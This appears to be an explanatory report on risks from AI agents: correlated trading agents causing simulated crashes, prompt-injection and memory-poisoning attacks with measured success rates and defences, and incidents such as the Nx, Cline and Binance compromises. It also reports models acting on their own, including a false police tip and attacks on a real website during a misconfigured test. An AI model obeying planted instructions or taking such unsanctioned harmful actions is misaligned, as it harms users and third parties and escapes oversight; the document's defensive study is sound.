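The simulated share is thinly traded. A sale worth about $12 million over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%, whereas the same sale would barely move shares in the largest companies. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed to make a crash nearly certain grew in proportion, to about 600, 1,500 and 3,000.

The agents are also unusually alike, so the researchers varied them in several ways.

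| Change | Headline runs that crashed, 200 agents | Headline runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DeepSeek agents | 92% | 100% |
| Mixture of all three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, such as retirees and day traders | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Decision cycles from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Varying the agents' timing helped most because it spread out their orders, but 600 agents with varied cycles still caused a crash in 97% of runs. Mixing the models made almost no difference, since all three usually sell on this headline. Giving the agents different personalities raised the number needed for a crash, but some Luna agents were now told to trade like momentum investors and began reacting to falling prices, which Luna had previously ignored. With these personalities, 400 Luna agents turned the ten-minute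 sale into a crash in every run.

Replacing live decisions with measured frequencies seems to have made little difference. When Luna made each decision in the ten minutes after the headline, 200 agents caused a crash in 9 of 10 runs, the same as when the simulation used measured frequencies.

The value traders are a more serious weakness. They always know what the share is worth, never run out of money and never leave. In the 2010 flash crash, many of the traders who normally bought shares switched off their systems. A simulation in which buyers always stay can't show what happens when a halt removes them. In this simulation, the halt mostly stopped sellers, so it could only help. If agents supplied most of the offers to buy, the same rule might leave other sellers without buyers.

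Wang and Saxena designed both the market and the safeguards, so it is not surprising that the safeguards suit the market. They varied 15 settings, and in each variation the halt and hard limits kept the falls within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents. The result therefore does not depend on one particular choice of settings, though every variation keeps the same basic market. Wang and Saxena suggest repeating the test in a simulator that imitates the order book of a real share.

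Agent designers have paid little attention to such safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs, and none described a halt that works without waiting for the model. Seven have public code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. But this code cannot place real orders, so anyone who used it for trading would also be subject to the broker's limits.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

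The danger of a shared headline depends on how similarly the agents respond to it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's answers that the gap between the share's price and its stated value could explain, and measured how closely the remaining parts matched. If *N* models are averaged, the variance of the average is

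variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one model's remaining part and ρ is the average correlation between two models. The first term shrinks as more models join, because their individual quirks cancel out. The second term stays the same however many there are. Ross and colleagues estimated it at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. An average over any number of these models is therefore about as steady as an average over two independent ones.

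Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built both. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect many of them. But Wang and Saxena cite a much larger study by Kim and colleagues, covering more than 350 language models, with similar results. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models also had more errors in common. Choosing agents from several companies therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

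Similar decisions are not always harmful. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, the agents saw an accurate estimate of the share's value and traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The more agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Wang and Saxena's agents received no such estimate, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

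Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had always traded in the right direction before, did so only 42% of the time. The comments also told the agents to use the lower value, so the test involved prompt injection as well as false information.

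Other simulations show that neither similarity nor capability has a simple effect.

- In *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets in which all the agents used the same frontier model behaved much as economic theory expects of rational traders. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five agents based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, it made more money by exploiting them, and prices became more volatile.
- In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the smallest of three models produced the most efficient market.
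- Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, filled markets with 20 copies of one model, or with 12 copies each of two. The agents expected recent price changes to continue, and price bubbles formed. Instructions that discouraged such habits made the bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made the bubbles larger.

Trading agents can sell together without copying one another. The agents in Wang and Saxena's market never see one another's decisions, but they read the same headline and respond to it in the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that in experiments by the US Federal Reserve, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. This finding doesn't contradict the concern about correlated agents, because herding means copying others, and agents that don't copy others can still react to the same news in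 the same way.

### How much money agents control

All these crashes happened in simulations. Wang and Saxena note that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a meltdown in real markets. How close those markets are to one depends partly on how many agents trade and how much money they control.

Robinhood's figures are the most detailed. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026. The number more than doubled by the end of September, but that was still only about one for every 180 of the company's 27.7 million customers. The accounts held more than $250 million in late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. This is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood.

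Wang and Saxena point out that the 1,500 agents needed for a crash in the market five times as deep would be only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. This comparison makes the danger look closer than it is, because each simulated agent holds shares worth $30,000, while the average Robinhood agent account holds roughly $1,700. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, equal to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. Even in the original thin market, 300 agents hold $9 million. Matching that would take more than 5,000 average Robinhood agent accounts with all their money in the same share.

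The total is larger than Robinhood's, since Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase have related services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. Some of Robinhood's plans could also make its customers' agents more alike. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model, GPT-Luna, free until the end of 2026, and an $8-a-month app will alert agents to shares that are attracting attention on social media. If many agents use both, they could hold the same small company's shares and read the same rumour about it.

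Finding out whether agents herd in live trading would require combining records from several brokerages that show which model each agent uses, what it holds and what it has just read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that measures such herding or records how agents at different firms act together.

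## Tests of agents that read hidden instructions

Someone who plants an instruction for an agent can choose the action, rather than hope that a false headline will lead the agent to sell. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2023. In one developer's tests from September 2026, hidden instructions worked in 0% to 57% of attempts on the same product, depending on the agent's task, the attacker's preparation and the safeguards.

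### How a line of text becomes an action

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes how an e-mail could contain hidden instructions for agents to forward the last month of internal messages to an attacker.

1. The user asks her agent to summarise her inbox.
2. The agent's software fetches the messages and adds them to the model's context. The hidden text arrives as ordinary text, like the rest.
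3. The model predicts what should come next. Its training has taught it to do what people ask, so a request to forward the messages is a plausible next step.
4. The software carries out that request with the user's own permissions.
5. The model writes a normal summary of the inbox. Unless the user reads the agent's log, she has no sign that anything else happened.

The attacker doesn't need to know who she is. The same e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes.

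Developers try to separate instructions from data by labelling each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training models to give the first two priority. But the labels are part of the same text, and the model only learns how much weight to give them. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that some of the most effective attacks in a public contest imitated such labels or the model's own reasoning.

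A model that ignored every instruction in outside content would be of little use. A programming agent has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, and a tenant may ask her agent to handle the requests in her landlord's e-mail. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user wanted, so the agent can't decide from the instruction's wording alone.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

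The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute. The American government's CAISI also took part. Each scenario gave the attacker a place to put text, in an e-mail, a file or a web page, and a specific harmful action to make the agent take, such as marking an urgent message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios the attacker also had to make the agent conceal the attack in its final answer.

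The 464 participants saw each model's response immediately and could revise their text as often as they liked. They knew the exact action they were trying to trigger and could read the earlier conversation, which real attackers rarely can. Most of the 13 models ran with reasoning mode off.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used tools such as e-mail, 3.1% against agents that controlled a computer screen and 2.5% against programming agents. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and not statistically significant.

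These rates understate what a finished attack can do, because every failed draft counts as an attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on the Chinese model Qwen3 VL. The 44 of these attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A company therefore can't rely on keeping its agent's model secret.

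Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes another contest, three weeks long and with large prizes, targeting agents as companies deploy them. That should give more realistic evidence than scenarios built for a test.

### Success rates in system cards

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without filters that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, the safeguards also included a second program that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

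| Task | Attempts | Attacker's preparation | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Training on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Longer training with more varied attacks | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Direct optimisation on these scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
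| Browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The attackers in the first three rows were programs that had practised on the test scenarios. Anthropic considers this easier for the attacker than real conditions, where an attacker doesn't know the target in advance and risks detection with every attempt.

In the programming test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a separate filter against hacking, which diverted about 64% of requests to that model. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may therefore have weakened the protection against hidden instructions. But it diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may have contained the more dangerous attacks, so we can't tell whether Fable 5.1 would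 have resisted them.

Anthropic explains in an account of its defences that browser agents are particularly exposed because every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry instructions, and the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The 0% failure rate for browsing is encouraging, but the attackers had not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its filters. Zero failures in 110 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.7% in similar scenarios.

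A perfect score can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a programming test. By September, with the filters off, the stronger attacker could succeed at least once in 36 or more of the 40 programming scenarios against every Claude model in Anthropic's comparison.

Attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests allow a rough comparison between companies. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, averaged over the scenarios, was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had its safeguards on, whereas the Claude models ran without filters specific to prompt injection.

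The collection also changes, so two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition. The Decoder had earlier reported a figure of 2.0% for Opus 5, less than half the later one. Between the two figures, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

### What half a percent means at volume

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

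1 − (1 − p)^n

Opus 4.5's contest rate was 0.5%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%, and an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success. The next table applies the formula to that rate and to two of Fable 5.1's rates without filters.

| Success per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
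| 0.07% (controlling a computer) | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.5 in the contest) | 7% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 2.64% (browsing) | 33% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula exaggerates the danger to a single agent under repeated attack. When Opus 4.6 controlled a computer without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 99.3% after 25. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Evidently, attacks on some tasks fail almost however many times they are tried, while attacks on others succeed early.

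Mass mailing also violates the assumption that attempts are independent, because an e-mail that works on one agent will probably work on many others of the same kind. Suppose 1,000 people use the same agent and receive the same e-mail. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the e-mail would compromise five agents on average. In the extreme case of dependence, the average is still five, but the e-mail has a 0.5% chance of compromising all 1,000 agents and otherwise compromises none.

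TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of these percentages is the probability that a particular company will suffer a breach. That probability also depends on how many attacks an agent encounters and what it has permission to do.

### Demonstrations in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. The agent has nine built-in tasks that start with a click, and it did not check whether the click came from a person. If the user had turned on the "Act without asking" setting, the agent read the material silently.

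In this attack, the model received what looked like a genuine request from its user, so the attack required no hidden text, and training the model to distrust web pages would not have helped. The software that accepts the click has to verify where the click came from.

Sandle (2026), in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*, reported on research called Friendly Fire, which found that attackers can lead AI security tools to run malicious programs. These tools are vulnerable because they have to examine hostile material, and many need broad permissions to do it. If an agent runs a malicious file it was supposed to inspect, the computer would have been safer without the agent. The research shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a typical company.

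### Memories that act weeks later

A hidden instruction can also take effect long after an agent reads it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden text. The text names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings and includes an instruction to always recommend it. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant sends her to that company.

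The harmful action was saving the note, so the review gap was already a month long when the user asked for help. To find the cause, a reviewer would have to trace the recommendation back to the note and then to the web page.

Forcepoint's example is hypothetical, but TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a 2025 experiment called MINJA, attackers planted false records by asking an agent ordinary-looking questions, without direct access to its memory. They planted records more than 95% of the time and later caused the intended harm more than 70% of the time. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are small or older models. A later paper on agents that handle health records notes that the experiment's conditions were idealised.

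Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. An unfamiliar company or wording meant to control future behaviour would raise the score. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold it until the user chose which to keep. The user would therefore check the new memory as it was being added, when deleting it does no harm. This check would work less well for the first memory on a subject, because there would be nothing for it to contradict.

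### Training models and filtering what they read

In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers can still make attacks succeed less often. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns to find weaknesses. In the company's own tests, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against the later GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol.

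These tests somewhat overstate the benefit of the training, because GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the tests. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Astra's figure on Gray Swan's collection was 8.5%, even with safeguards on, though this was still well below Sol's 27.0%. In another test, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board where posts urged them to reveal private information or approve improper access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

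OpenAI aims to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate work, but it doesn't report alongside these results how much the training reduced that ability. The reduction would be large if the training simply made the model more suspicious of everything, as a warning did in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment with false notices.

Filters can catch attacks that the model would have obeyed. In both programming tests, Anthropic's filters stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Yet with the stronger attacker, the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The filters mostly forced the attacker to make more attempts, which is much more useful if someone notices the failed attempts and blocks their source.

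Anthropic does not report how often these filters interrupt legitimate work. Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items a week, five of which contain attacks. A filter that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 100 false alarms. If each one stops the agent until its owner responds, she may turn the filter off.

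### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Training and filters both depend on a model or a program recognising an attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs in which untrusted text can't determine what the agent does, though their contest did not test any. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a design, called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. It could protect the property manager whose agent pays repair invoices, one of which contains a hidden instruction to change the bank account.

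1. A planning model sees only the manager's request and writes a short program: find the invoices, extract the supplier and the amount from each, look up the supplier's account in the address book, and pay.
2. A second model reads the invoices and extracts the suppliers and amounts. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before every payment, it checks a rule such as "pay only accounts from the address book".

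The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot add a step or change the account. The instruction could still cause that model to report the wrong amount. CaMeL offers little protection against a false invoice or headline, because the program will use whatever value it receives.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The seven-point loss is moderate, but it would be greater for work in which the next step depends on what a document says, because the planning model can't write a program in advance for "do whatever my landlord's e-mail asks". Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets the agent take account numbers from invoices would allow the attack again.

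Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information flow control, in which software labels data by source and sensitivity, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and applies fixed rules before each action. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it. Spotlighting only makes a mistake less likely, whereas a fixed rule blocks a forbidden action even if the model has been misled.

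### Denying an agent one of three powers

An agent can leak private data to a stranger if it has access to that data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but each removal limits an agent that manages an inbox in a different way.

| What the owner removes | Why the leak fails | What she gives up |
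|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has no secrets to send | Help with her own correspondence |
| Untrusted text | Strangers can't reach the agent | Summaries of mail from new senders |
| Outward action | The agent can't send anything | Automatic replies, forwarding and bookings |

An agent with no outward channel can't leak data even if it obeys every hidden instruction, so the benefit of this defence doesn't depend on the model's attack success rate. Its protection does depend on finding every channel. An agent that can open web pages, for example, can send data out in the addresses it requests. None of the contests or system cards measures this defence.

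The rule also covers fewer risks than it appears to, because an agent without private data can still delete files or waste money if it reads a hostile instruction and can act on it. Requiring approval for outward actions would keep the agent more useful than removing those actions, but safety would then depend on the person who approves them.

A trading agent that follows the news needs all three powers, because it has to see its owner's holdings, read text from strangers and place orders. If it couldn't read the news, it could react only to prices, and if it couldn't place orders, it could only give advice. Its owner can limit the third power by letting it trade but not transfer money out of the account. A hidden instruction could still cause a bad trade, but it could not make the agent send the owner's savings to the attacker.

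## Incidents in deployed agents and automatic updates

In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, which had loaded it before anyone had checked it properly. This is the best-documented failure of its kind, though it involved no attacker or language model. There is much less public documentation of attacks on deployed AI agents, and in some of the best-known incidents nobody seems to have planted anything for an agent to read.

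### The file that crashed eight million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release the small files describing new attack techniques in stages. It regarded them as configuration data, not code, and sent them out quickly because new attacks spread quickly. A customer who had chosen an older version of the program could therefore still receive the newest file at once.

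CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers.

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for detecting a certain kind of attack. The template's definition listed 21 values to examine, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and the first four releases that used the template, the rule for the 21st value was a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor never had to look for the missing value.
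3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that required a specific 21st value. An automatic checker passed the file because it also assumed that the sensor supplied 21.
4. Sensors that loaded the file tried to read a 21st value, reached memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. More than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That is an average of over 100,000 a minute. CrowdStrike does not say when someone first noticed the problem, but detection took at most 78 minutes and probably less.

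Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later, but it couldn't repair the ones that had already crashed. The sensor starts early when Windows loads, so many of those computers crashed again at every restart until a technician removed the file by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online, but airlines had cancelled flights in the meantime.

CrowdStrike released the file partly because of the earlier test and the four successful releases. These were weaker evidence than they looked, because none had used the faulty part of the template. The company had checked the new file against a description of the sensor instead of loading it on an actual sensor. Testing it on a single ordinary Windows computer would very probably have revealed the fault.

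### Releasing an update in stages

CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines (a canary release), then to successively larger groups. After each stage it waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance, and it can withdraw the file before the next stage. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the additional stages and checks as completed.

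A staged release can limit the damage from a faulty update much more than faster detection can. Suppose a company sends a file to 0.1% of its customers' eight million machines, then to 1%, 10% and the rest, with an hour between stages. If the file crashes every machine that loads it and reports arrive within half an hour, the company can stop the release after 8,000 crashes instead of eight million. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn its file after 39 minutes instead of 78, about four million machines would still have crashed, assuming a steady rate. However, most customers in the staged release would wait three hours for protection against a new attack.

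A staged release also avoids a problem people raise about package cooldowns, which is that nobody finds the fault if everybody waits. Some users always get the update first, and the supplier monitors what happens. But this catches only faults that show up in the data the supplier collects. A crash shows up within minutes, whereas a file that secretly copied passwords could pass through every stage.

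### Malicious packages and the agents they found

Automated installation also helped to spread the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, which was online for two and a half hours. An attack in August 2025 used the victims' own AI agents. Thieves stole a publishing token for Nx, a popular tool for building large JavaScript projects, and released versions with a malicious installation script.

The script searched for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for programming agents such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. If it found one, it started the agent with the permission prompts turned off and told it to search the computer for sensitive files. The script then posted what it had collected in a public folder on the victim's GitHub account.

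Some victims had not asked for an update. An extension for VS Code fetched the newest version of Nx just to check its version number, and this ran the script. The first public warning came about two hours after the first malicious release, and npm removed the affected versions about two hours later. Removal stopped new infections, but victims still had to replace every password and token that the script might have copied, and they could not undo the exposure of private files.

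In this attack, a program already running on the computer gave the agents an instruction directly, rather than through a web page, and to the agents it looked like a request from the owner. Permission prompts could not protect the owner because the same program could turn them off. Any limit would have had to be out of the program's reach, for example in a separate virtual machine that held the agent but none of the owner's passwords.

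In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm and compromised more than 500 packages without anyone directing each step. When it found a publishing token on an infected computer, it used the token to add copies of itself to the owner's other packages. The assumption of a constant number of harmful actions per minute doesn't hold for a worm, because each infection can cause several more. A worm may therefore do more damage in the last hour before someone stops it than in all the earlier hours together.

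### An instruction in a bug report

In one confirmed case, an agent was exploited through content it read. Cline, which makes a programming agent of the same name, used another agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands.

On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit an AI agent that Cline used to read bug reports. An instruction in the title of a bug report could make the agent run an attacker's program. That program could tamper with files that Cline's release system later reused, and so reach the tokens with which Cline published its software. Cline switched the agent off and tried to cancel the tokens, but it cancelled the wrong one, so an exposed token still worked.

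On 17 February someone used that token to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly refused to recommend in Chen and colleagues' tests. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. The damage was small because OpenClaw is genuine software, but the attacker could have chosen a program that steals passwords.

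The agent's part in the attack was over before the first customer was affected. Switching it off closed the original vulnerability but had no effect on a credential that had already leaked. Investigators of such an incident need to find out what the agent exposed as well as what it did. Users could remove OpenClaw, which makes this case easier to undo than the Nx attack.

Few other publicly confirmed attacks are as clear as this one. Security researchers have demonstrated many more, but they normally report them to the developer without anyone being harmed.

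### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools in the theft. Whether this was an attack on an agent through its input depends on how they used the tool. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters story based on Binance's first full report, describes the sequence of events.

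In June an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else was on the team. In September someone claiming to represent a nonexistent company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. This engineer downloaded malicious code as part of the interview process. On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

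This account is consistent with the attackers controlling an employee's computer and using the AI tool as that employee could have. Nothing in it suggests that they planted a document or a false report for the tool to read. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reuse of stolen credentials, did not require a language model.

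On present evidence, the Binance theft was a case of stolen access, not prompt injection or information injection. A filter that screened incoming documents for hidden commands would probably have found nothing. Stricter limits on what the tool could reach for one engineer might have helped. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that Binance's findings are preliminary and that outside experts are reviewing them, so this classification could change.

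The theft is still relevant to stopping an automated process because Binance noticed it fairly quickly but could not stop it. Radar Digital gives the times in UTC.

| Time, 29–30 October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Thieves move 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets |
| Afterwards | An internal alert leads Binance to investigate and suspend withdrawals |
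| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer |
| 00:10 | Binance finishes cancelling the thieves' permission to use one of the wallets |

Suspending withdrawals blocked only the usual way of moving funds. The thieves had gained access to the service that approves transactions and used it to grant themselves standing permissions to move funds outside the withdrawal system. Binance had no ready procedure for cancelling these permissions and had to develop one during the theft. European trading rules address a similar problem by requiring a firm's kill function to cover every exchange where the firm has outstanding orders. A kill switch for an agent would likewise have to cancel any permissions the agent had given to others.

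About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen or intercepted by early November, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. Its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but not the AI tool. The omission is understandable a few hours after a theft, but anyone who classified the incident from that statement alone would have missed the tool's role.

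### Actions that nobody planted

Some of the longest delays before human review involve actions that originated with the model. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went undetected for about two months, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by its models on real websites. Defences against prompt injection and false news would not have addressed the cause, because the model was not responding to planted content. A false tip that misled detectives could have done most of its harm long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

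Another set of incidents began with a false statement that nobody intended as an attack. Anthropic had told models in a hacking test that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left them connected to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

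This resembles information injection, because the models received false information about their situation, but that false belief does not fully explain what they did. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept working on the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for this behaviour, but it does not cover the police tip, which had nothing to do with hacking.

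*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that Anthropic has since added. A program watches for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For the actions the program recognises, this removes the review gap instead of shortening it, because nothing takes effect before the person responds. A false tip sent through an ordinary web form might not look like an attempt to break out, especially if the model was supposed to have internet access.

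### Times to detection

Detection means different things in different incident records. For malicious packages, detection time runs from when the package becomes available to the first report. Other records give only the time when someone withdrew the content or when the damage became obvious, so the table states which measure applies to each incident.

| Incident | What the system took in or did | Time to detection | What people could undo |
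|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Computers loaded a faulty file | At most 78 minutes, when CrowdStrike withdrew it | Computers, after repairs that took days |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Automated builds installed a malicious release | 1 h 19 min to first report | Installation, but not the theft of data |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | Users could install a malicious release | 1 h 45 min to first report | Installation, but not the theft of data |
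| Nx, August 2025 | Computers ran a malicious script, which used local agents | About 2 hours to first public warning | Passwords could be replaced, but private files had leaked |
| Cline, February 2026 | Users installed an unauthorised release after an attack on an agent | At most about 8 hours, when Cline replaced it | Users could remove the added program |
| Binance, October 2026 | Attackers used an internal AI tool | Apparently 9 days, when the theft began | About 45% of the money frozen or intercepted |
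| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | A model sent a false tip on its own | About 2 months | Police had marked the tip as spam |

How visible each problem was seems to explain these differences better than how sophisticated the system was. People notice millions of blank screens without any monitoring, and security companies constantly scan public packages. But nobody outside Binance could see what its internal tool was doing, and an additional message on a police website looks much like the others.

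Quick detection did not always lead to a quick stop. PyPI took 72 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM after the first report, and Binance needed hours after its alert. Knight Capital's faulty software ran for about 45 minutes in 2012 while the firm's staff could see that something was wrong. At Binance and Knight Capital, preparing the response in advance would have saved more time than a faster alarm. This may not be true of PyPI, where detection took slightly longer than the response.

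The table probably makes detection look faster than it usually is because, like the studies of malicious packages, it leaves out whatever nobody has found yet, including agents' own mistakes.

### Why counting incidents does not give a rate

An incident report can show that a failure is possible outside a laboratory and roughly how long it lasted. To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers would also need to know how many agents were running, what they read and how many failures went unreported. Suppose 100 harmful incidents happen each year and companies disclose 5. If a new law leads companies to disclose 20 the following year, the public count quadruples even though the agents are no less safe.

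Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closer to a proper count because Anthropic looked for cases instead of waiting for reports. But dividing the four models it found by 481 million would not give a useful estimate of the risk for other companies, because the problem arose in tests built by one outside partner, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Most agents never work under those conditions.

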